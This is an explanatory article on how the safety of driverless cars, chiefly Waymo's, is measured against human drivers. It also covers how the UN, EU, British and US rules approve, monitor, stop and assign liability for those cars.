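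The middle column depends on how Waymo builds its benchmark. The company starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, then keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. Location makes a large difference, since the human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark and 2.49 in the Los Angeles one.

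Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each of them has crashed once in 100 miles. A company knows only its own cars' miles and crashes, so comparing its crash rate with the rate of one per 200 miles would make its cars look twice as dangerous as they are.

Another adjustment favours the company. According to a federal estimate, people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes or for crashes in which airbags deploy.

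### What outsiders have found

Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently with 56.7 million miles of data. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the main results, including 85% fewer serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Reviewers can check the method, but the researchers work for the company they are evaluating. Waymo does release the crash list and mileage, so others can repeat the calculation.

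The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, did its own analysis of crash reports that several companies filed from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, then judged which of the remaining 736 an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Only 22% met that standard, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars. Over about 50 million miles, the Waymo cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers did, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

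The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, which is the best reason to trust it. The results for all police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where IIHS had little data. San Francisco had 35% fewer.

Insurance claims are another way to check safety, because they reflect whether somebody had grounds to demand money from the company. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against people driving cars from 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than older cars, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

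Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or opened an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one, the collision with the child in Santa Monica, involved a moving Waymo hitting somebody when it might plausibly share the blame. The descriptions come from Waymo's own reports to the regulator and may be biased in favor of its cars.

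### How many people have died?

At least two people had died by June 2026 in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. The first was Mikhael Romanenko, 27. In January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*. Police arrested the Tesla's driver. The second was a motorcyclist. In September 2025 he ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and another car then hit him, Understanding AI reports. The man whom a car knocked into a Waymo in Dallas died in August 2026. Waymo's latest figures end before then and do not cover Dallas.

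Two deaths in 271.3 million miles gives Waymo's cars a rate of 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.02 for the country as a whole. With so few deaths, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 2.7, so it might be about a tenth of the national rate or more than twice as high.

The national rate is also a poor match. It counts each death once, but the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the fair comparison for a single fleet is somewhat higher than 1.02. It also includes fast rural roads, where crashes are more often fatal than on city streets. AGI Friday's blog post *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* estimates that Waymo's cars are at least 3.2 times less likely than people to have a fatal crash, but calls the figure "almost meaningless" for lack of data.

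Waymo has had too few serious crashes, about three, to show whether the 95% reduction in such crashes applies to deaths too. Both fatal crashes appear to be among them. That is an unusually high share, perhaps because a cautious car avoids most of the crashes it can influence, leaving those in which somebody else hits it very hard.

Waymo does not publish a death rate because, it says, its cars have not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It has published the human benchmark it intends to use, which will make it harder for the company to pick a more flattering one later. With two deaths so far, it needs 617 million miles for a significant result. If its cars keep driving 50 million miles a quarter and nobody else dies, they will reach that total in early 2028. The fleet is growing, so they could reach it sooner.

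### Does new software reset the evidence?

Reimer points out that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of those miles were driven by versions no longer in use. If every update counted as a new driver, the company would never collect enough miles to prove anything about deaths.

Waymo replies that researchers studying technologies like automatic braking routinely combine different versions, and even different manufacturers. Most of its miles are also recent. Judging from the published totals, a year of updates does not seem to have made the cars more dangerous. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reports that by the middle of 2025, Waymo's cars had been in 34 crashes with an airbag over 96 million miles, where human drivers would have had 159. That is 79% fewer. Subtracting those figures from the latest ones leaves about 46 crashes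 in the following year, against 278 expected, or 83% fewer. The comparison is rough because the areas and methods changed a little in between.

A past trend cannot rule out a bad update next week, though, and the whole fleet would receive it. At their present rate, Waymo's cars have about one airbag crash a week. If an update doubled that rate, the company would see about nine in four weeks instead of four or five, which might barely be enough to reveal the problem. Serious crashes happen about once every five months, so it could take years to notice that they had doubled.

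Robotaxis can also fail all at once, unlike human drivers. Understanding AI reports that at the start of April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and that several crashes seem to have followed.

### Roads and crashes outside the comparison

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in cities with hardly any snow, so it can't show how safe the cars are in northern winters or on freeways, from which California barred the company's driverless cars in November 2026. Because risk varies so much from place to place, Waymo accepts this limit and also argues against using a national average.

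A fleet's safety record in other cities is some evidence of how safe it will be in a new one, but confirming that the record carries over takes time. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars drove 8.6 million miles without a serious crash. Human drivers would have had about two, but a fleet as dangerous as they are would still have a 15% chance of having none. The evidence is already much stronger for crashes causing any injury. Waymo's cars had about seven, and human drivers would have had 56.

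The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, and the car stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. Two minutes later, according to Understanding AI, an SUV steered around the Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

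Leaving such cases out is fair in one sense, because police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that nobody hit. But if driverless cars stop in dangerous places more often than people do, the method will miss some of the harm. In most of the mistakes that Understanding AI found in its review, the car stopped where it should not have or stayed there too long.

Waymo must have slightly fewer injuries because so many of its cars are empty. But crashes that set off the Waymo's own airbags were also 95% less frequent than the benchmark, and an airbag opens whether or not anybody is sitting behind it.

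### Who might be worse off?

Average safety can improve while one group's risk rises. *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), by the American transport research group TRIP, shows how uneven the risk is now. Motorcyclists die at a rate of 28 per 100 million miles, 36 times the rate for people in cars. Pedestrians and cyclists made up 21% of all road deaths in 2025.

A "10% safer" rule would not protect pedestrians and cyclists. Suppose driverless cars had done all the driving in the United States that year, and deaths had been a fifth higher among pedestrians and cyclists and a fifth lower among everyone else. Total deaths would have been almost 12% lower, so the cars would have passed, but deaths among pedestrians and cyclists would have risen from 7,677 to about 9,200.

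Waymo's figures show nothing like this, as injuries to pedestrians fell more than injuries overall. The smallest improvement was in rear-end collisions, where injury crashes were 48% below the benchmark. Most of the people in those crashes were probably in or behind a Waymo that was braking or stopped.

The data so far include only seven crashes that injured pedestrians, too few to show whether safety has improved as much for children or people in wheelchairs as for healthy adults. Waymo's summary also lists only the most severe injury in each crash, not who suffered it or how many others were hurt.

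### What simulation can show in advance

All of this evidence comes from cars already in service. Before the first driverless trip, a company must rely on test drives with a supervisor, simulation, and replays of human drivers' crashes. These methods overlap. Kalra and Paddock explain that when a supervisor takes over, engineers can simulate the next few seconds to find out whether the car would have crashed without help.

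In one replay study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

The first result is less impressive than it sounds. If a drunk driver ran a red light, any car that stops at red lights would have prevented the crash. The second is a better test of skill, because the software has to cope with somebody else's mistake.

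Replays also contain only crashes that humans had, so they can show that a machine avoids human mistakes but cannot measure how often it makes new ones. A person would not stop in a freeway lane for over two minutes because a route was outside a permitted area, and would not lose track of where a pedestrian had been each time she seemed to be a different kind of object, as Uber's test car did.

A simulation is credible if its predictions come true. The simplest check is to repeat a simulated manoeuvre on a test track with a dummy pedestrian and compare when the car detects the dummy, how hard it brakes and where it stops. Engineers can also feed in the start of a recorded trip and see whether the simulated traffic then behaves like the real traffic. Both checks are more useful for brakes and sensors than for people, because a pedestrian may react to the car in a way that no recording shows.

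In a more demanding test, the company would write down its predicted crash rate for a new city before starting there, so that others could compare the prediction with the results. Waymo says its road record already serves a similar purpose by confirming afterwards that its approval process works. That record gives some reason to trust the next approval. If a company had no record, a regulator would have to trust simulations that nobody has yet tested against driverless traffic.

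Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever methods developers invented, and wanted rules that could change as evidence came in. That suggests starting with a small fleet at low speeds, so that a poor injury rate can be detected within a few million miles, while a death is still unlikely.

### The cost of waiting

If driverless cars can be proven safe only by driving them, a government that requires proof before allowing them on the road will wait indefinitely while people die in crashes. RAND compared two scenarios. In the first, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. In the second, regulators delay sales until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect, and people adopt them faster. By 2070, the cars have saved 1.1 million lives in the first scenario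 and 580,000 in the second.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Introducing driverless cars early saved more lives than introducing them late in every scenario over the long run, and in most over the short run. Cars introduced early start replacing human drivers sooner, and they improve faster because they drive more. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and says this did not influence the work.

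The model assumes that somebody can tell when a car is 10% safer, but finding that out would take those 24 billion miles of driving. A regulator following this policy could not tell a car that was 10% safer than human drivers from one that was 10% more dangerous. The RAND article acknowledges that there was no accepted way to measure when a car had reached a given level of safety. Kalra warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than a delay would. She thought the right time to introduce the cars was probably when they were between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

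Waymo has followed neither scenario. It opened its service in 2020 in part of one metropolitan area and expanded as its record grew, so it could improve the cars using experience in real traffic without first selling them to everyone. If the benchmark is right, its cars have been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same miles. A ban until 2040 would have prevented that benefit, though the actual reduction is smaller because some of those miles were driven empty or replaced a bus ride. But a Waymo has fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as a human driver, so the service reduces the total as long as it replaces at least one mile of human driving for every five and a half miles it drives.

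Neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin thinks the evidence is now strong enough to make delay unethical. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* quotes his comparison with medical trials, which doctors stop early when a treatment works so well that continuing to give other patients a placebo would be wrong.

The comparison with clinical trials leaves out consent. Patients in a trial agree to take part and hope to benefit, but a cyclist beside a driverless car has not agreed to the risk. Under the RAND policy, early driverless cars that were barely safer than human drivers would kill some people who would have lived if humans had kept driving. Many of those saved in return would be drivers and passengers decades later.

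The cyclist never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, so this objection is much weaker if the new cars lower the risk to cyclists as well as the average risk. Waymo's figures suggest that its cars do both on city streets. Those figures would not justify releasing a car that was 10% safer overall if nobody had measured its effect on cyclists.

Outsiders cannot do this check for most other companies. American regulators require companies to report their crashes but not their mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which provides its mileage voluntarily. Tesla redacts the descriptions of its crashes, and the Chinese government publishes no crash data for robotaxis, according to Understanding AI.

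## What oversight must be in place before the first driverless trip?

No one can approve or stop a driverless car's swerve as it happens, so people have to supervise the car before and afterward. Before the first trip, an authority has to decide whether to let the car drive, and someone independent of the maker has to check the evidence. Once the car is in service, investigators need its data, an authority needs the power to take it off the road, and someone has to be responsible for any harm it causes. Arizona had hardly any of this in 2018, when it let Uber test in Tempe without first reviewing the company's safety plans.

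The UN rules of 24 June 2026 are the broadest attempt so far to put most of these things in place in many countries at once. They cover cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation. They apply only to automated driving systems, not to driver assistance, and leave liability to national law.

### Who gives permission?

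Governments let new vehicles onto the road in two ways. In the EU, Britain and Japan, an authority approves a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator can investigate afterwards. The UN forum therefore adopted the same technical requirements under two agreements, whose effects Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) compares:

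| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| Members include | EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it | Each country decides whether to write it into its own law |
| Does one country's approval count in the others? | Yes | No |

More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on the global rules for self-driving cars, all in favour, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Thirteen countries voted for the version under the 1998 agreement.

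Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations notice of 30 July gives governments six months to object, although UN News had expected the regulation to take effect about a month after the vote. More than a fifth of the parties, at least 13, would have to object to block it. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or opted out.

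The 1998 version is not binding by itself. *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), from the American regulator NHTSA, says that each signatory should start work on adopting some or all of the text, and give written reasons if it cannot. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, from the law firm Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its own regulations.

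Mutual recognition saves makers from repeating the same tests in every country, but it also means they have to persuade only one authority. If that authority wrongly approves a system because it has too few engineers who understand driving software, the mistake spreads to every country that accepts its approvals. National and local governments can limit the damage by deciding for themselves where a driverless service may operate.

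Britain plans to require self-driving cars to be authorised as well as pass vehicle approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The detailed safety principles must aim to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain become safer as a result. A company with a good reputation, enough money and the ability to do the job must also take responsibility for how each authorised car drives. A service with nobody in charge inside the car needs a licensed operator as well. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

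The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. They are set out in a European Commission regulation, which has a consolidated version dated March 2026. The EU can also accept approvals under UN Regulation No. 185, because EU vehicle law already incorporates UN regulations, according to a text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

China currently relies on national pilot schemes and local permits. It helped to draft the UN rules, according to People's Daily Online's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). A Chinese delegate explained that the country's own regulation builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer that satisfies the UN rules may therefore still have to meet further requirements in China.

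### Zoox, the Cybercab and Texas

American federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, and the law requires them to be specific and objective. None includes a test of whether software can drive. A company that installs driving software in an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals therefore needs no federal permission to run the car without a driver.

Removing the steering wheel and pedals creates a legal problem because some standards assume that a driver will use them. A maker can apply for an exemption if it can show that its design is as safe as a standard one. The exemption normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

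Zoox, owned by Amazon, builds a small shuttle with facing seats and no manual controls. The company at first certified that the shuttle met the standards. NHTSA investigated, and closed the case in 2025 when it gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides. In summer 2026, it granted the exemption Zoox needed to charge passengers.

Tesla's Cybercab also has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla put Cybercabs on the road in Austin, Texas, without going through the exemption process, and NHTSA opened an investigation, according to *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026). Bode quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, who calls Tesla's decision "gobsmacking" and thinks the agency had used the Zoox case to make clear that it expects companies to apply for exemptions.

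Bode is a fierce critic of Elon Musk, and opening an investigation does not prove that Tesla broke the law. If the Cybercab meets every standard that applies to it, Tesla needed no exemption. But the dispute matters beyond mirrors and pedals because NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption, such as extra reporting on how the software performs. A maker that certifies its own car avoids those conditions.

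That leverage may soon shrink anyway. In January 2026 NHTSA asked the public which standards no longer improve safety but hold back new technology. It is sensible to drop a rule about pedals for cars that have no driver. But if NHTSA removes all such rules without adding any about driving, it will also remove the main occasion when a federal official examines a driverless car before the public rides in it.

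States fill part of the gap. California issues separate permits for testing with a person at the wheel, testing without one and carrying the public. Texas long let companies operate with little state approval. After robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, it began requiring licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

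Texas's 2025 law requires a company that wants to run a commercial driverless service to declare that its cars can obey traffic law, record data, meet federal standards and stop safely if the system fails. The company must also have insurance. The state can suspend or withdraw its licence if the cars endanger the public. The law is a real improvement, but officials mostly rely on the company's declarations and do not test the driving. One of those declarations concerns the federal standards, so the outcome of the Cybercab investigation could also affect Tesla's position in Texas.

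Congress could replace this patchwork. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. According to Sidley, the bill aims to clarify and expand NHTSA's authority and replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. A single framework would help companies that operate in many states, but it would reduce safety if it overrode state permits before NHTSA had any driving requirements to replace them.

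NHTSA is meanwhile updating its voluntary guidance on subjects including safety cases, remote assistance and emergency crews. The public can comment until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a paper the agency gave to the UN group. NHTSA cannot punish companies that ignore the guidance.

### How the UN rules check a maker

Approval under the UN rules begins with the manufacturer, which must have a safety management system. This is a set of procedures and responsibilities for finding and controlling dangers from the first design to the last day of service. Auditors from inside and outside the company examine the system periodically.

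An auditor might ask who can delay a software release, what happens to an engineer's warning, and whether managers act on near misses. Such an audit would probably have found the failings in Uber's self-driving division before the Tempe crash, without a test drive.

Good procedures don't guarantee a safe car, so the maker must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The maker must define those conditions, including the area, road types, speeds, weather, light and other traffic. It then breaks its overall safety claim into smaller claims and supports each one.

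For example, suppose a maker claims that its car is at least as safe around schools as a careful and competent driver. That claim depends on several others:

- The car recognises a school and knows when children are likely to be arriving or leaving.
- It drives slowly enough to stop for a child who appears from behind a parked vehicle.
- Its sensors detect a small child as early as they detect an adult.
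- The software keeps tracking the child if it reclassifies her.

An assessor can then look for the claim with the weakest evidence. In the Santa Monica crash, Waymo's evidence that its car reacted quickly would not establish the second claim, which is about the car's speed beforehand.

A safety case also exposes assumptions. If Uber had written one for Tempe, it would have had to state that a person in the car would notice a pedestrian the software failed to handle. An assessor could have asked for evidence that supervisors stayed alert for hours, and Uber did not have that evidence.

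### Simulation, test track and road

The evidence in the safety case comes from three kinds of testing. Simulation can cover thousands of variations of a scene, including ones too dangerous to stage. Engineers can repeat a manoeuvre exactly on a track, using a real car and a dummy. Tests on public roads expose the car to odd behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. The maker must also show that its simulator is credible and explain where it becomes unreliable.

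The authority can check the results by demanding demonstrations and running its own tests. Draft guidance collected by GlobalAutoRegs allows these tests within the car's declared conditions, at their edge or outside them. Tests outside those conditions are valuable because a car approved for dry roads will sometimes meet sudden rain, and it needs to detect the rain and change its behaviour.

If a car crashes during testing, the draft guidance requires the maker to find the root cause. If the driving system contributed to the crash, the maker must show that it has fixed the problem before the system can be approved. The guidance also advises makers to test the system with a range of people like its future users, not just engineers, because an engineer who helped build the car may understand a warning that would confuse other people.

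How much testing is enough remains a matter of judgement. A European Commission proposal for the guidance suggests looking at which conditions, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules the tests cover, but states that none of these alone can show that coverage is adequate.

### Why there is no fixed driving test

In March 2026, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026).

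A fixed test suits a part with one main job, such as a seat belt, which either holds at a given force or breaks. A driving system has to cope with an endless variety of streets, so passing 50 known scenarios is weak evidence that it can handle a new one. Developers can also tune software to a known test. Volkswagen cheated by programming its diesel engines to recognise an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. A driving system trained on the official scenarios could likewise perform better in the test than on the road, even if nobody intended to cheat.

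Flexible rules also have a weakness, because the maker writes much of the safety case that the authority uses to judge the car. The maker chooses the scenarios, the simulator and the measures of success, and it knows far more about the car than any official. Two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree. With a fixed test, a rival company or a consumer group can repeat the procedure and publish the result.

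The performance requirements are general. Sidley quotes a rule that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and another that when the system cannot avoid a collision, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The German trade magazine Autohaus describes the demands on driving skill as modest in *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*.

The requirement to reduce severity matters most for the choices that Awad and colleagues wrote about, but it does not specify how to weigh a passenger's broken leg against a cyclist's risk of death. A maker could satisfy it with several rules for dividing the danger, so an authority that wants to know which rule the car follows will have to ask for it in the safety case.

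The EU's 2022 regulation gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of driving for services comparable to today's cars, buses and lorries. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, compared with roughly one per 98 million for American drivers. A target like this gives an assessor something definite to argue about, though no maker could prove before launch that its car meets it.

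The best arrangement is probably a mixture of fixed tests and a safety case. A short set of fixed tests can catch a car that fails to brake for a child, and the authority can add scenarios that the maker has not seen. In the safety case, the maker then has to explain why success in those tests should carry over to real streets. The UN rules allow an authority to do all this, but a weak authority can also approve a well-written file after very little testing.

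### What must makers report afterwards?

After approval, the UN rules still require the maker to monitor its cars in service, investigate safety events, report important ones to the authorities and use what it learns to correct the safety case. For example, if the maker assumed that cyclists rarely overtake on the right but its cars keep meeting cyclists who do, it must revise that assumption.

Each car must also have a data recorder. Recommendations on GlobalAutoRegs call for it to log when the system switched on or off, when the car left its approved conditions and how it responded to a failure. In a collision, it should also store how the car moved and what its sensors detected. Investigators must be able to read the data in a standard format through an electronic interface, and the maker must supply whatever they need to interpret it. With such data, investigators would avoid much of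 the dispute over who or what was driving in the recent Tesla crash in Vallejo, although the UN rules would not cover that car because its system only assists the driver.

Crashes are too rare to provide much early warning, so regulators are also interested in near misses. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested two possible warning signs on records of human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The signs were the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision if nobody changed course. A randomly chosen crash looked riskier than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time when judged by distance, and 83% of the time when judged by time to collision.

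These results are useful, but crashes are so rare compared with normal driving that most individual alarms would still be false. A regulator could more safely use such measures to compare a whole fleet before and after a software update. If close calls with cyclists doubled in a week, the regulator could act before a cyclist was killed.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International pointed out in April 2026 that the reporting rules require no report when a failing car stops in an unsafe place. A driverless car that stopped in a freeway lane for two minutes, as a Waymo did in October 2025, might therefore go unreported if nobody crashed.

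In the United States, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and driver assistance. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew this requirement for three years in a streamlined form focused on safety-critical information. The change may remove some of the reports of trivial bumps that now fill the database, but it will not add the missing mileage figures.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. Air accident investigators work on the same principle, which makes it easier for engineers to admit mistakes. Other manufacturers can then fix the same fault in their own cars before it kills someone.

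The second protection is criminal law. An authorised company or licensed operator commits an offence if it withholds safety-relevant information from the government or provides safety-relevant information that is false or misleading. The penalty is higher if this causes death or serious injury. An authority that relies on a safety case has to trust what the maker writes in it, so the threat of prosecution partly replaces independent tests.

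### Who can stop the cars?

An authority that gives permission also needs a quick way to take it back. The British government will be able to suspend or withdraw an authorisation, fine a company, or order it to correct a problem. A European authority can withdraw its approval of a vehicle type. In the United States, a state that issues permits can suspend them, while NHTSA's main tool is a recall. A recall of driving software is often an update the company sends to the cars over the internet.

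Legal power is useless if nobody can carry out the order safely. A British paper for the UN group, also on GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes four kinds of remote support. Besides remote assistance and remote driving, it describes fleet management, which means observing the cars without taking part in the driving, and remote termination, which means switching off a driving feature until somebody lifts the order.

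Remote termination is the closest thing to an emergency stop for a whole fleet, but if it stopped 3,000 cars wherever they were, some would block freeways, tunnels and ambulances. An order to halt should normally let each car finish its trip or reach a safe place, and then prevent it from starting another.

A fleet can also stop without being ordered to, as robotaxis did across Wuhan in April 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed that makers prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Such a plan would cover who clears the roads, how police reach someone with authority, and how passengers get out. Texas already asks for a plan for emergency crews, and it would be sensible for every authority to see one before the first trip.

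Germany's law on driverless cars requires a "technical supervisor", a person who must be able at all times to switch the system off and to approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes when it cannot continue alone. The supervisor need not watch every car constantly, so the law does not require anyone to supervise a swerve as it happens.

### Who answers for a crash?

Liability rules set out in advance who pays and who can face prosecution. Without them, a victim may spend years in court trying to prove whether the owner, the carmaker, the software company or the person in the front seat was responsible. The person in the seat is often the easiest to blame, as in the Tempe case.

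British law will give that person, the "user-in-charge", immunity from any offence arising from how the car drives while an authorised system is driving it. If the car runs a red light or hits a pedestrian, the authorised company answers to the government. The user keeps other duties, such as having insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts. The immunity ends if the car prompts the user to take over and the user fails to do so in the time allowed.

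This immunity would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez. Uber had hired her to supervise tests of an unfinished system, so under British law she would still have counted as the driver. The rule protects customers who believe an official promise that the car can drive itself, but it does little for employees who supervise the tests behind that promise.

Immunity for the user does not make anyone else guilty. If a car kills someone through an error the maker could not reasonably have foreseen, there may be no crime, although the government can still suspend or fine the company. Compensation does not depend on a conviction. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the maker.

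In Germany, a victim usually claims first against the vehicle's owner, who is liable for injuries even when not at fault. A robotaxi's owner is normally the company running the service. When a car is driving itself, the law doubles the usual limits on liability, to €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. The owner must have insurance, so an injured cyclist can get compensation without proving what the software did wrong. The maker has separate duties and may be liable if the car was defective.

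New EU rules on defective products will make claims against makers easier. They apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and they treat software as a product. A maker can be liable for a defect introduced in a later update, or for failing to supply an update the car needed to stay safe. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the car was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult.

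These presumptions matter for cars that run on trained networks, because an injured cyclist could hardly be expected to explain which of millions of learned values made the car turn towards her. The rules still do not define how to divide danger fairly. A maker could argue that the car behaved as intended in an emergency with no safe option, and a court would have to decide whether that design gave the public the safety it was entitled to expect.

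The United States has no comparable federal law. Victims usually sue under state law, and the result may depend on whether they claim that the car was defective or the operator was negligent. The prospect of a large award gives companies a strong reason to be careful, but many cases end in private settlements, so other makers and the public learn little from them.

Assigning liability helps people after a crash and gives companies a reason to prevent one, but it cannot replace checking the car beforehand. Compensation does not bring back someone who was killed, and a company that is short of money may take a risk that would bankrupt it if things went badly.

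### What is still missing?

The FIA, which represents motoring clubs and governs Formula One, welcomed the UN rules but does not regard them as proof that the technology is safe. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), advocacy director Stefano Ammirati calls for closer attention to how automated and conventional vehicles interact. He also wants clear liability, consistent rules for people who may have to take over, and better education for drivers, who often confuse driver assistance with self-driving.

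Ammirati is right that the UN rules cannot settle liability, since they deal with vehicles and not with courts. His concern about people who take over from the system is more serious for the rules. According to Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), the rules cover both systems that need a person to take over and systems that don't, and those that do must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

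Governments were proposing changes to this part within four months of the vote. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group want a gradual handover, in which the car gives up control only as the person takes it, and the car resumes driving if the person does badly. They also want the car to switch off its built-in entertainment when a handover begins. These look like basic protections, given how long some drivers take to respond.

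The drafting group has left other large subjects for its next phase, including what a car should do when expected help from remote staff doesn't come, and the use of a single trained network for everything from seeing to steering. A Japanese paper on GlobalAutoRegs notes that such networks are hard to inspect, that engineers may not be able to reproduce their behaviour, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. A safety case needs a system that can be inspected, reproduced and traced in this way, so a maker using such a network may have to offer much more test evidence in place of an explanation.

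Britain has also found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment method, and some assessment methods have no matching requirement. An authority could therefore approve a car without checking that it meets every requirement. Careful guidance can fix much of this, but it cannot create new duties, so some gaps will need amendments. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group sent a guidance document to the UN forum in November 2026.

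### A checklist before saying yes

The table lists what a regulator should have before the first driverless trip and shows which systems require it. The British column describes the Act as it will work once fully in force. "Later rules" marks subjects that the Act leaves to later regulations.

| What the regulator needs | UN rules | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse permission beforehand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Federal only for exemptions; some states |
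| Audit of the company's safety management | Yes | Yes | Later rules | No federal rule |
| Safety case for stated conditions | Yes | Yes, in a similar form | Later rules | No federal rule |
| Tests of the driving that officials can check | Yes | Yes | Later rules | No federal rule |
| Data recorder that investigators can read | Yes | Yes | Later rules | No federal rule for driving software; Texas requires a recorder |
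| Reports of safety events in service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for certain crashes |
| Power to stop the cars | Yes, by withdrawing approval | Yes | Yes | Federal recalls; state permits |
| A party answerable for injuries | Left to national law | Makers, for defects | Insurer pays first | Mostly state law |
| A rule for dividing unavoidable harm | Only a duty to reduce severity | Partly | Not in the Act | No federal rule |

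The EU column is marked "partly" because the EU bans favouring occupants and weighing people by personal characteristics, but those bans don't determine whether a car may endanger one bystander to spare several people.

The UN and EU systems formally require much more than the American one before a car carries its first passenger, but that doesn't mean Europe's robotaxis are safer. Waymo built its strong record under the American system, partly because it voluntarily did many of the things the UN and EU require and expanded slowly. The table shows what a regulator could demand from a less careful company.

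An authority with limited staff should start with the safety case, the recorder and the power to stop the fleet, because without them it would have to wait for a crash to learn of a problem. The safety case commits the maker to definite claims, the recorder lets investigators test those claims, and the power to stop the fleet lets the authority act if they are false.

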